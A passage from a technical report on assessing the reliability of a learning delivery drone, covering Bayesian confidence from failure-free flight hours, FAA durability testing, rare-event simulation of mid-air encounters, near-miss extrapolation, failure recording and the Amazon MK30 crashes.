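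Finally, the estimate depends on detecting every failure. If monitoring detects only 60% of losses of control, 3,000 hours without a recorded failure support an upper bound of 1 in 600 hours. A brief excursion outside the flight volume is easy to miss if the faulty position sensor that caused it also records the track.

### Adding prior evidence conservatively

Bayesian inference includes what the team knew before the trial, which the zero-failure bound leaves out. The team assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, then updates them with the flight results. Unlike the classical calculation, this gives the probability that the claim is true, given the evidence and the starting beliefs.

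Those beliefs, called the prior, are hard to state in full. After simulation, bench tests and checks of the backup, the team might be 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 hours. It probably can't say how that 80% is spread across rates from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in a million, or how high the rate might be if the belief is wrong. An analyst could choose a convenient curve to fill the gaps, but after a trial with no failures the answer may depend heavily on that choice.

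Conservative Bayesian inference takes every complete prior consistent with the partial belief and reports the lowest resulting confidence. Zhao and colleagues proved which prior gives that lowest value. For a trial with no failures, it puts the favourable 80% at exactly 1 failure in 10,000 hours, the highest rate consistent with the belief, and the other 20% just above the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000. Of the rates that would make the claim false, those just above the limit are the ones that failure-free flying does least to rule out.

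With $\theta$ as the prior confidence, $\epsilon$ as the rate it refers to and $r$ as the permitted rate, the confidence after $T$ failure-free hours is at least

$$C(T)=\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon T}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon T}+(1-\theta)e^{-rT}}$$

For the delivery aircraft, $\theta=0.8$, $\epsilon=0.0001$ and $r=0.001$. After 1,000 hours:

$$C(1000)=\frac{0.8\times0.905}{0.8\times0.905+0.2\times0.368}\approx0.91$$

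After 3,000 hours it is 98%. An assessor who starts with a different belief gets a different result from the same flights:

| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | After 1,000 hours | After 3,000 hours | Hours needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 79% | 4,800 |
| 50% | 71% | 94% | 3,300 |
| 80% | 91% | 98% | 1,700 |
| 95% | 98% | 99.6% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at 95% confidence needs no trial, while one who starts at 20% needs more flying than the classical bound requires. The hours needed also depend on the failure rate in the prior. If the 80% confidence applied to a rate of 1 in 2,000 hours, the team would need about 3,100 hours to reach 95%. If it applied only to 1 in 1,000, confidence would stay at 80% however long the trial lasted, because the worst-case prior would give the good and the bad aircraft almost the same failure rate, and no trial could tell them apart.

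The team therefore has to defend its 80% as carefully as its flight log. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be as good as their developers believed. A maker of electric motors may be able to answer that. A new neural network that detects wires has much less history behind it, so 80% would be hard to justify for the obstacle detector.

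Even with a strong prior, very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate. Bishop and colleagues report that, by the classical calculation, showing that self-driving cars match the fatality rate of average American drivers takes 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than those drivers still needs 69 million miles without a death.

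### What one failure does

A failure during the trial changes which prior is the worst. The team then also has to say how reliable this type of aircraft could possibly be. Suppose it accepts that motors and batteries make anything better than one failure per 100,000 hours unrealistic. If the aircraft loses control once in the 3,000 hours, confidence in the claim falls from 98% to about 44%. Bringing it back to 95% would take about 3,200 more failure-free hours, provided nobody changes the aircraft. Confidence drops so steeply because a very reliable aircraft would hardly ever fail in 3,000 hours, so a failure suggests that this aircraft is less reliable than that.

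The type of failure also matters. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor for self-driving cars that can fail either by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They compared assessors who knew the type of each failure with others who knew only the number of failures. But when there were no failures, all the assessors needed the same amount of evidence.

After one failure, the results diverged. One assessor knew the type of error and had ruled out a perfect monitor, but not a monitor that never made that type of error. This assessor's confidence fell to zero, and no amount of further success could restore it. Another assessor had set a tiny minimum probability for each type of error. After about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, this assessor needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as the analyses that ignored the type of error.

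Zero confidence is an extreme result that comes from taking the most sceptical belief still allowed. But the comparison shows that an assessor can apply a conservative method to a vague log and still reach an optimistic answer. If the log omits the failure types, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and keeping the lowest confidence. It is far easier to record during the trial whether the delivery aircraft's backup acted needlessly or failed to act.

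### Starting small and expanding

People under the first flights face a risk that depends mostly on whether the team's belief is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, express this as a sum. If the safety claim is true with probability $p_L$, the failure probability is at most $q_L$. Otherwise, it could be as high as $q_H$. The risk on the next flight is then at most

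$$p_L q_L+(1-p_L)q_H$$

Strigini (2025) supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, and the other 10% have a probability of 1 in 100. A passenger on a new model would then face a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the less safe 10%.

The same calculation applies to the delivery aircraft, using flight hours. Suppose the range tests have ruled out anything worse than 1 failure in 100 hours, and the team is 80% confident in a rate of 1 in 10,000 hours. The expected rate at the start could then be as high as 1 in 480 hours, about twenty times the rate the team believes. This figure would barely change if the rate the team believes were a hundred times lower. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the worst-case estimate improves to about 1 in 5,400 hours. The first thousand hours are therefore the most dangerous,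 and the team should fly them over farmland.

In their 2022 paper, Bishop and colleagues turn this into a method for deciding how quickly to expand, which they call "confidence bootstrapping". Instead of estimating a failure rate, they ask how much further the system can operate before the chance of an accident becomes unacceptable. The assessor starts with a probability $P$ that the design contains no fault capable of causing an accident. After $T$ safe hours, the confidence that the next $kT$ hours will also be safe is at least

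$$\min_{\lambda}\frac{P+(1-P)e^{-\lambda(1+k)T}}{P+(1-P)e^{-\lambda T}}$$

For 95% confidence, the required starting beliefs are:

| Further hours after 1,000 safe hours | Prior confidence needed that the design has no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| 200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 82% |
| 5,000 | 92% |
| 100,000 | 95% |

In the last row, as much confidence is needed before the trial as after it, so the flying adds almost nothing. The safe record adds much more for modest steps.

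A growing fleet uses up those further hours faster. With 92% prior confidence and a fleet of constant size, one safe year covers the next five. If the company adds aircraft at a steady rate from the start, that year covers only about 17 months. In another example from Bishop and colleagues, a company runs five vehicles in a two-year pilot and then adds ten a month. The covered period drops to ten months when production starts. Adding three vehicles a month for the first year of production instead keeps it above 15 months.

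The method depends on believing that a neural network contains no dangerous fault, which few engineers could believe. Bishop and colleagues don't expect such confidence for cars on public roads. They offer an approximation for early operation, in which a very low failure rate has nearly the same effect as zero. For the delivery aircraft, this approximation is useful only for a short time. Even if engineers correctly believe that the rate is 1 failure in 10,000 hours, there is a 5% chance of a loss of control in about 500 hours, which a fleet flying 100 hours a day completes in five days. The argument still supports starting small, but it can't justify rapid growth at that failure rate.

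### Durability and reliability tests in the United States

Low-risk drones can get type certification, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design, through failure-free flying, which the FAA calls durability and reliability testing. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) covers electric drones that fly no higher than 400 feet, stay away from open-air crowds and have a kinetic energy of at most 25,000 foot-pounds (about 34,000 joules). One pilot may supervise up to 20 of them. The delivery aircraft's kinetic energy at top speed is about 3,000 joules, well below the limit.

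The aircraft must complete the test without any failures. In the Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for the Hummingbird, a 15-pound delivery drone made by Wing, the FAA lists four outcomes that count as failures: loss of flight, loss of control, loss of containment, and an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. An industry group asked the FAA not to count automatic landings at safer places. The FAA said it would still count them unless it had accepted those places in the test plan, because the test measures the aircraft's reliability, not the harm a failure does.

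The number of flight hours required varies by drone, because the applicant proposes a reliability level and the FAA agrees on a means of compliance that depends on it. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, suggested a limit such as one failure in a billion flight hours for onboard systems that avoid other traffic. Demonstrating that rate by flying would take 3 billion hours. The FAA declined to prescribe a failure rate.

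Population density originally determined how much testing an applicant needed, which is consistent with the greater risk to people on the ground in denser areas. After public comments, the FAA (2022) changed the basis in its criteria for Amazon's MK27-2 to the limits prescribed for the operating environment, and did the same for Percepto's System 2.4. Applicants must still describe population density as one of the operating conditions. After the FAA published the criteria for these models, each design still had to pass its tests to earn a type certificate. Wing applied in September 2018, and its criteria took effect in February 2024.

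ASTM requires at least three aircraft and a fixed configuration. Its minimum programme includes three flights at 105% of maximum take-off weight and three at each temperature extreme, but only one demonstration at the wind and gust limit. One demonstration is very little evidence of how often the aircraft would fail in such winds. If those winds make up 1% of service hours but the aircraft meets them for only 15 minutes of a 3,000-hour programme, the failure rate in service could be as high as 1 in 8 hours by the earlier formula. The real rate is probably far lower, but showing that requires simulation, engineering analysis or more flights in strong wind.

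The FAA and industry disagreed most clearly about how to treat failures. The Small UAV Coalition argued that one failure shouldn't automatically restart the count of flight hours if the applicant finds the cause and proves a fix. The FAA replied that it would decide case by case, depending on how much redesign was needed, and might reset the hours to zero. Suppose a drone fails at hour 2,000 and the FAA asks for only 1,000 more hours. If the fix works and causes no new problem, the earlier hours may still be useful. If the fix does nothing, the record is one failure in 3,000 hours, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 630 hours rather than 1 in 1,000. The FAA's caution is therefore reasonable, although a full reset discards good evidence when the fault is minor, such as a loose connector.

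The obstacle detector could go through this process as fixed software. The wind compensation could not in its present form, because ASTM asks the applicant to explain how the aircraft will keep a static configuration throughout the demonstration. The company could freeze the compensation both for the test and in service. If it wants the aircraft to keep learning, it would have to persuade the FAA to treat the update rule as the fixed part of the design.

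## Using simulation and near misses to study rare failures

Flight hours alone cannot show that the delivery aircraft meets EASA's collision limits. Engineers therefore estimate each factor in the earlier air-risk calculation from the evidence that suits it best. In place of unresolved encounters, they count near mid-air collisions, called near collisions here, in which the two aircraft pass within 500 feet (150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. The collision rate is then

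$$\text{collisions per flight hour} = \lambda_e \times P(N\mid E) \times P(C\mid N)$$

Here $\lambda_e$ is the number of encounters per flight hour, $P(N\mid E)$ is the chance that an encounter becomes a near collision, and $P(C\mid N)$ is the chance that a near collision ends in a collision.

The company can estimate $\lambda_e$ from traffic data, such as radar tracks and radio broadcasts along its routes. It estimates $P(N\mid E)$ by simulation, because nobody can arrange enough dangerous encounters in the air. Flight tests supply measurements for the simulation, such as how far away the camera detects a helicopter and how quickly the aircraft turns. $P(C\mid N)$ depends mostly on the sizes and paths of the aircraft, so engineers can estimate it by simulation too.

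Suppose a route through controlled airspace has one encounter every ten hours, and one near collision in 100 ends in a collision. To meet EASA's limit of one collision per billion hours, at most one encounter in a million may become a near collision. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, say only that the probability of a collision given a near collision, $P(C\mid N)$, is probably below 0.1. If it were 0.1 instead of the 0.01 assumed here, at most one encounter in 10 million could become a near collision.

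### Building encounters from traffic data

An encounter model is a statistical description of how two aircraft move in the last minute or so before they pass. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) describes models built from nine months of American radar data. The data contained 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites, while a model from the 1980s used 1,683 encounters from 12 sites. Even the larger dataset contains few near collisions, so engineers use the models to generate millions of new encounters with similar statistics.

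To create an encounter, the program randomly draws a starting situation, including altitude, speed and climb rate. It then repeatedly draws changes in speed, climb and turn, with probabilities that depend on the current situation. If air traffic control has warned a pilot, the two aircraft's movements are related, so a "correlated" model draws them together. If the aircraft meet without a controller's help, an "uncorrelated" model draws each aircraft's movements independently.

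Radar data have gaps where the delivery aircraft flies. More than 85% of gliders carry no transponder, the radio that reports an aircraft's altitude to radar, so the researchers used satellite-navigation tracks for gliders and similar aircraft. The altitude bands in the uncorrelated model start at 500 feet (about 150 metres), well above the delivery aircraft's 60 metres. Weinert, Edwards and colleagues (2024) developed typical flight paths for small drones in *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling*, but the company would still need data on low-flying helicopters near its own routes.

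### Plain random simulation

The simplest way to estimate $P(N\mid E)$ is to simulate $N$ encounters drawn at random from the model and count the near collisions. If the true chance $p$ is small, the relative standard error of the result is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

Estimating the probability $p$ that an encounter ends in a near collision with an error of 10% requires about 100 simulated near collisions. If $p$ is one in a million, that takes about 100 million simulated encounters. A processor that simulates 100 encounters a second would take 12 days. But if a camera-based system has to run on its own flight computer in real time, 100 million encounters of 30 seconds each would take 95 years.

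Plain simulation was practical for ACAS X, whose decisions come from a table of numbers that a program optimises in advance. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, tells pilots to climb or descend. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce results that compare it with its predecessor, TCAS, on three sets of encounters:

| Encounter set | Encounters | Near collisions per 10,000, TCAS | Near collisions per 10,000, ACAS Xa |
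|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5.96 million | 2.18 | 1.74 |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 4.36 | 3.63 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 |

ACAS Xa did better on all three sets. The SAVAL set had about 27,000 near collisions, so its sampling error would be below 1% if every encounter carried equal weight. But the near-collision rate for ACAS Xa was twice as high on SAVAL as on LLCEM, and about 100 times as high on SA01. The choice of encounters therefore affected the estimated rate far more than sampling error did.

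### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous encounters more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the probability of encounter $x$ in the original model and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered one, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 for a near collision and 0 otherwise. The ratio $p/q$ is the weight, which is small for encounters that the altered model produces too often.

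Suppose another aircraft turns suddenly towards the delivery aircraft in one encounter in 10,000, and one in 100 of those turns leads to a near collision. The chance per encounter is one in a million. The team now simulates 20,000 encounters and includes the turn in half of them. It should see about 100 near collisions, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002:

$$\hat p = \frac{100\times0.0002}{20{,}000}=10^{-6}$$

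This gives the same 10% error with 5,000 times fewer simulations.

However, the method can produce an estimate that looks precise but is wrong if the altered model rarely produces another type of failure. Suppose ordinary encounters, without the turn, also cause a near collision once in a million. The true chance is then two in a million. If the simulation includes only 10,000 ordinary encounters, there is a 99% chance that none of them causes a near collision, in which case the estimate is half the true value. If one does, its weight of about 2 makes the estimate roughly fifty times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language models, calls this problem "under-coverage".

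Engineers can choose $q$ with the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the sampling over several rounds. Another option is subset simulation, which *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes as breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, one encounter in ten might bring the aircraft within 1,000 metres of each other, and one in ten of those within 700 metres. After six such steps, the final event would have a chance of one in a million.

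### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way to make a system fail. At each moment of a simulated encounter, a search program chooses the random disturbances, such as how the other pilot turns or climbs. The encounter receives a score:

$$\text{score}=\sum_t \log p(x_t\mid s_t)+\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if there is a near collision}\\-d & \text{if there is not}\end{cases}$$

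Here $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ is how likely disturbance $x_t$ is in situation $s_t$, $R_E$ is a reward for causing a failure, and $d$ is the closest distance between the aircraft. The distance term guides the program towards failures, and the sum of logarithms favours likely disturbances. Over thousands of attempts, the program learns which choices score well. It doesn't need access to the internal workings of the system under test.

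Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS Xa by searching 100 two-aircraft encounters for near collisions, and found them in 18. In a separate comparison that gave the search and plain simulation equal computing time, plain simulation found none. In some of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond, so the pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft. In a three-aircraft test, the search found cases in which every aircraft received conflicting coordination messages. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

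The researchers started with encounters that were likely to end badly and then searched for disturbances that made them worse, so the result of 18 in 100 is not a near-collision rate. The simulator also had perfect sensors and pilots who always complied after a fixed delay, so the search could not find failures caused by sensor noise or a pilot who ignores the instruction.

The methods therefore answer different questions:

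| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random simulation | A probability | Needs very many runs for rare events |
| Importance sampling | A probability | May miss failures that the altered model rarely produces |
| Subset simulation | A probability | Needs a measure of how close each run came to failure |
| Adaptive stress testing | Examples of likely failures | Finding none doesn't show that none exist |

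The delivery team could first use adaptive stress testing to learn how its aircraft fails, then design its importance sampling to cover those failures.

### What flight tests added for ACAS X

While developing ACAS Xa, engineers flew 279 scripted encounters in two major test campaigns. They used the data to check and update their simulation tools, and the flights also revealed several performance problems. Katz and colleagues explain that such tests are not meant to demonstrate that a system meets its safety requirements. Once a system is mature, airline pilots and others who fly routinely can test it in unscripted encounters. For ACAS Xa, this stage took place across the United States over nine months and led to changes in the traffic alerts and the software that tracks other aircraft.

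This division of work is a good model for testing the delivery aircraft. Even a few flights can show that a simulator gets the detection distance or turning rate wrong, because every encounter provides a measurement. Checking the near-collision probability directly would take far more flights, because most encounters end safely.

### Learned detection and the ViSafe trials

Camera-based detect-and-avoid systems add a neural network that may fail to detect the other aircraft. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) trained such networks with more emphasis on errors that matter for safety. The best version had 37% fewer near collisions in simulation than a network trained in the usual way.

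*Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reports flight tests of a similar kind of system. ViSafe uses neural networks to find other aircraft in camera images, then a control barrier function, like the X-62A's filter, to steer away. The networks stay fixed in flight, so ViSafe is a learned system. The researchers mounted its 1.6-kilogram equipment on an Aurelia X6, a six-rotor drone. The intruder was either another multirotor or a faster fixed-wing drone, and the two aircraft approached each other at up to 144 kilometres per hour.

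The team flew about 80 hours at Nardo airfield in Pennsylvania and a test range in Leesburg, Virginia. It describes two runs per configuration, although the results for Leesburg appear to cover three. The simulation had 12,000 runs, with 200 for each of 60 combinations of weather, approach and height. Without avoidance, every run broke the minimum separation by design. These are the violations with ViSafe switched on, for the three approaches that the team both simulated and flew at Nardo:

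| Position of the other aircraft | Violations in simulation | Violations in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Above the horizon | 605 of 6,000 (10%) | 0 of 6 |
| Below the horizon | 5,466 of 6,000 (91%) | 4 of 6 |

The flights support the simulator's main finding that ViSafe does much worse when the other aircraft is below the horizon. Kapoor and colleagues say the system struggles to track an aircraft against a rapidly changing background, and suggest that the networks learned misleading shortcuts from their training images. Most crewed traffic would be above the delivery aircraft, but a helicopter taking off from a hospital would start below it.

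Six flights are far too few to validate the percentages. If the true violation rate above the horizon were 10%, there would be a 53% chance of seeing no violations in six flights. That result is also compatible with a true rate as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Below the horizon, where four of six flights had violations, rates from 22% to 96% are plausible.

The lower violation rates in flight are not yet enough to support the researchers' conclusion that the simulation gives a conservative estimate, because the simulated head-on encounters were tighter. In the runs without avoidance, where ViSafe wasn't steering, the aircraft passed about 20 metres apart in simulation and 41 metres apart in flight. This could explain some or all of the difference in violations. A fair comparison would recreate each real flight in the simulator with the same paths and light.

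The testers also chose the encounters instead of drawing them from an encounter model, so these violation rates are not rates in service.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses can provide evidence sooner than collisions because they happen more often. The team would need 30 million hours without a collision to support a claim that the aircraft meets EASA's limit for uncontrolled airspace, one collision per 10 million hours. If one near collision in 100 ends in a collision, the team could instead show that near collisions occur less than once in 100,000 hours, which would take 300,000 hours without a near collision.

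The saving depends entirely on the figure of one in 100. Extreme-value theory offers a way to estimate it from how close the near misses came. The team counts every pass with a clearance below some threshold $u$, fits a curve to those clearances, and extends the curve to zero, where the aircraft touch. With the standard curve for this purpose, the generalised Pareto distribution, the chance that a near miss becomes a collision is

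$$P(\text{collision}\mid\text{near miss})\approx\left(1+\xi\,\frac{u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets how quickly closer passes become rarer, and $\xi$ sets the shape of the curve's tail. With a threshold of 150 metres and $\sigma$ of 30 metres, the results are:

| Shape $\xi$ | Chance that a near miss becomes a collision |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 32 |
| 0 (the limit of the formula) | 1 in 148 |
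| −0.1 | 1 in 1,024 |
| −0.2 | Zero |

With fifty near misses, the standard error of $\xi$ would be about 0.14. If the best estimate of $\xi$ were zero, all four rows would remain plausible. Fifty near misses are therefore too few to estimate the collision rate precisely, but the method can still help the team notice a worsening trend.

A more basic objection is that near misses and accidents may have different causes. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 near misses happen because the delivery aircraft turns a little late, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a collision. In the other ten, the camera never detects the other aircraft, and the chance is 1 in 20. Late turns would then cause about 0.1 expected collisions and missed detections 0.5. A curve fitted to all 1,000 clearances would mostly describe late turns, which account for only about a sixth of the expected collisions.

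In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, the pilots of one aircraft followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. Near misses in which both crews obeyed TCAS would have provided little evidence about the risk of that accident. The delivery team should therefore sort near misses by cause before it extrapolates from them. If a cause has produced only one or two near misses, the team has too little data to fit a curve and should investigate that cause directly.

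### A failure the simulator leaves out

Running more simulations cannot reveal a failure that the simulator doesn't model. Suppose low sun on a wet lens hides a helicopter and causes a near collision once in 10,000 encounters, but the simulator doesn't model wet lenses. After 100 million simulated encounters, the estimated rate is one near collision per million, with a statistical error of 10%. The true rate is about 101 per million. On the controlled-airspace route described earlier, the collision rate would be about a hundred times EASA's limit.

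The real near-collision probability can be no higher than the simulated one plus the chance of a failure that the simulator doesn't predict:

$$P_{\text{real}} \le P_{\text{simulated}} + P_{\text{unpredicted}}$$

Only real encounters can put a statistical limit on the last term. To rule out with 95% confidence an unpredicted failure that occurs once in 10,000 encounters, the team needs about 30,000 real encounters without one. At one encounter every ten flight hours, that takes 300,000 hours. If the team had 279 representative encounters without such a failure, it could rule out only failures more common than about one in 93. Scripted encounters on sunny days would not rule out the wet-lens failure.

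A team should never present a simulated failure rate of one in a million on its own in a safety argument. It should also report how many real encounters it has compared with the simulator, in which conditions, and how high a failure rate those comparisons could have missed.

### When the aircraft learns from simulated data

A simulator can be accurate for an aircraft that doesn't learn and still be misleading for one that does. If simulated gusts are smoother than real ones, the wind compensation's update rule produces a different learned state in the simulator than it would over the town. The team would then be measuring the failure rate of an aircraft that behaves differently from the one being flown.

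Importance sampling can cause the same problem. If gusty air makes up 20% of service but the team raises it to 50% in simulation, the wind compensation gets more practice in gusts and may handle them better than it would in service. Weighting each flight separately corrects how often gusts occur, but not what the aircraft has learned from them. The team would have to weight the whole history, and those weights soon become extreme. For a history of 100 flights with 50 in gusty air, the weight is

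$$\left(\frac{0.2}{0.5}\right)^{50}\left(\frac{0.8}{0.5}\right)^{50}\approx 2\times10^{-10}$$

A few unusual histories could then dominate the estimate.

Separating the learning from the search for failures is more practical. The team first simulates many months of flying in realistic weather and saves the learned state at random points. It then starts each rare-event simulation from one of those saved states, and the aircraft adapts only during that encounter. To check the first step, the team can run sensor recordings from real flights through the update rule and compare the resulting parameters with those from simulated flights in similar weather. If they differ, the team should correct the simulated wind or sensors before relying on any failure rate from the simulator.

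## Recording and investigating failures during a trial

Failure rates depend on how the team classifies events, and some events fit more than one class. On 18 November 2025 an MK30, Amazon's delivery drone, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden in Waco, Texas, and made an automatic emergency landing. According to Flying magazine, the FAA opened an investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aircraft accidents, called it a "non-action event" and did not investigate. The FAA's durability and reliability criteria would probably count it as a failure, because the drone made an emergency landing outside a recovery area. The drone arguably never lost control under EASA's definition, because a contingency procedure dealt with the problem.

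### Rules to settle before the first flight

The team should define events by quantities that the aircraft records, so that nobody has to decide afterwards how alarming an event was. These are possible rules for the delivery aircraft, with illustrative limits:

| Class | Definition | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Any loss of control, including an unplanned parachute opening | The whole fleet stops flying |
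| Near miss | Another aircraft within 150 m horizontally and 30 m vertically, or an obstacle within 2 m | No departures on that route until someone has reviewed the recording |
| Exceedance | A recorded value outside its limit, such as two height sensors that disagree by more than 3 m | Review within a day, and a fleet stop if a second aircraft does the same |

Exceedances are a standard tool of flight-data monitoring, and ASSURE's *A20 Final Report* (2021) discusses their use for drones. They matter in a short trial because they are usually far more common than failures.

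Two people outside the development team should classify each event separately, without knowing which version flew. If they disagree, the more serious class stands until a third person decides.

A pause has to take effect quickly, because aircraft with the same software can fail in the same way. Two MK30s fell four minutes apart at Amazon's Oregon test range in December 2024. In Arizona the following October, a second MK30 hit a crane while its operator was still examining the damage from the first. Waiting for a meeting to approve a pause would have taken too long both times. The ground software should stop departures automatically as soon as one aircraft goes down or unexpectedly stops transmitting.

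Deciding what to do with aircraft already in the air is harder. The December drones lost power as they began to land, so ordering the second one home early might have caused the same crash sooner. In another test flight investigated by the NTSB, engineers noticed data dropouts and abnormal motor speeds and decided to end the flight. The pilot ordered an automatic landing, and after a small descent the motors went to idle. If the delivery team suspects the landing software, it should send any aircraft still flying to an empty part of the range before it descends.

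Someone who is not responsible for the schedule should decide when flights resume. That person should ask for a testable explanation of the failure. For example, if a false height reading stopped the motors, the same reading should stop them again in a bench test.

Before the first flight, the team should also give the authority a list of what it will publish whatever the result:

- flights and hours for each version and test stage
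- every failure, near miss and takeover, with its cause if known
- every flight left out of the count, and the reason
- every pause, and what changed before flying resumed

### What a learning aircraft has to record

An ordinary flight log contains position, speed, attitude, motor commands and battery condition. When a learning aircraft fails, investigators also need to know how learning had changed its software by the time of the failure.

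| Record | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Version | Obstacle detector, update rule, backup, map and ground software |
| Learned state | All parameters and memory at take-off, then at regular intervals |
| Inputs used for learning | The exact values and times that the update rule received, including readings it rejected |
| Parameter changes | The old value, the new value and the prediction error behind the change |
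| Monitor decisions | The safety margin, the threshold and any sensor the monitor ignored |
| Takeovers | Who or what took control, when, why, and with which commands |

Trial records should include data from ground software because it can affect the flight. RecallCheck's *Kitty Hawk Heaviside2*, a copy of an NTSB record, describes a test accident in which a software timing error made the aircraft hard to control. The manufacturer traced the error to a battery-charging script that an operator had not properly stopped at the ground station. A recorder that covered only the flight software might have captured the timing error but not its cause.

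Storage is a minor problem for a small model. If the wind compensation has 500 parameters of four bytes each and updates them 50 times a second, recording every state takes 180 megabytes per half-hour flight. With ten million parameters, it would take 3.6 terabytes. For a model that large, the team could save the full state once a minute, which takes about 1.2 gigabytes per flight, and record the inputs in between. Software on the ground can then recompute the missing states.

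To replay an event, an investigator loads the software version and learned state from take-off, then feeds the recorded inputs to the update rule in their original order. The recomputed parameters should match the saved ones. If they don't, the log may be incomplete, the software may differ from what flew, or there may be small differences in timing or rounding. The replay should use the same type of processor as the aircraft to limit those small differences. Once the parameters match, the investigator can simulate the same gust with an earlier learned state. If the simulated aircraft gets through the gust with Monday's state but not with Friday's, what it learned during the week probably contributed to the failure.

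All of this fails if nobody saved the starting state. Suppose one parameter $\theta$ sets the fraction of a gust that the aircraft cancels, and each measurement suggests a value $g_k$. The update rule moves the parameter a small fraction $\eta$ of the way towards it:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta\,(g_k-\theta_k)$$

If the replay starts from the wrong value $\theta'_0$, its error after $n$ updates is

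$$\theta'_n-\theta_n=(1-\eta)^n\,(\theta'_0-\theta_0)$$

After a calm week, the aircraft takes off with $\theta_0=0.4$. Ten seconds later, after 500 updates with $\eta=0.001$ in air where every measurement implies $\theta=1.0$, it cancels 64% of a gust and crashes. An investigator who starts the replay from the factory value of 1.0 would see the aircraft cancel the whole gust, and might blame a motor for the crash. If the flight had lasted a minute, only 5% of the starting error would have remained, but a neural network with many parameters may never lose the effect of its starting point as cleanly.

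The aircraft should write its learned state to permanent memory during the flight. One MK30 in the Arizona collisions lost its battery on impact, and anything held only in working memory would have been lost when the power failed. After an event, the crew should stop the update rule and copy the learned state before anyone restarts the aircraft, because it might otherwise learn from the crash.

### The Pendleton test crashes

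The published records of the following accidents don't describe any aircraft that changed its own parameters in operation. All the aircraft appear to have been fixed systems, so the accidents provide evidence about software releases, sensors and maps, but not about how to investigate a learned state that has drifted.

RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the NTSB's probable cause for the December 2024 crashes at Pendleton, Oregon, as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. The finding does not mention rain or hardware.

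Claims Journal reported that the MK30 lacked the previous model's backup, a pair of switches that closed on contact with the ground. The previous model registered a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed, so two working switches would have overridden a false lidar reading in the air. This hardware explanation for the crashes is plausible, but it comes from three unnamed people, and Amazon rejected the idea that keeping a replaced system would have prevented them.

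By early 2025 Amazon had completed 5,166 test flights totalling 1,300 hours. It describes in detail two faults it caused deliberately, a stopped motor and a disabled flight computer. Neither would necessarily show how the landing software responds to a false height reading. Amazon doesn't say which tests the new software had passed before the crashes.

Amazon paused its drone delivery service in January 2025 to upgrade the software. According to Daleo's *Amazon Temporarily Pauses Drone Delivery Service*, Amazon said that the crashes were not the "primary reason" and that it was acting because dust could disturb an altitude sensor. The FAA approved the changes, including those to altitude sensing, on 12 March. Amazon said the drone now used several sensor inputs so that one false lidar reading could not cause an accident. Deliveries resumed after more than two months, according to Daleo's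 *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*.

During the pause, Amazon wrote that it had never had "an actual safety issue" with the sensor that dust could affect. That may be true of dust in service, but a customer reading the statement would not have learned that two test drones had fallen weeks earlier because of a wrong altitude reading. A commitment to publish every failure would have prevented this omission.

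Another MK30 crashed at Pendleton during the pause, on 21 February 2025, while Amazon was testing the aircraft's emergency landing function. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes how the team placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the drone, descended, hit the cart and came to rest. It then made an unplanned vertical climb, began to oscillate and fell.

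In this test, the aircraft hit an obstacle and also took off again after landing, two hazards that a team might otherwise examine separately. The NTSB gave the failure to keep clear of the obstacle as the probable cause, but it did not explain the second takeoff or report any software change or repair. Amazon said there had been no mechanical malfunction, which leaves open whether the software wrongly estimated the aircraft's state after the impact. A log of the aircraft's estimate of whether it was on the ground could help to answer that.

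The NTSB filed one finding under "Aircraft control - Pilot", although it reported that the aircraft itself detected the other drone and descended. Someone searching accident records for pilot error could therefore count an automatic function's failure as a human one. The delivery team should record failures under separate categories for the pilot, the learned software, the backup and the ground crew.

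### A crane and a tree that were not on the map

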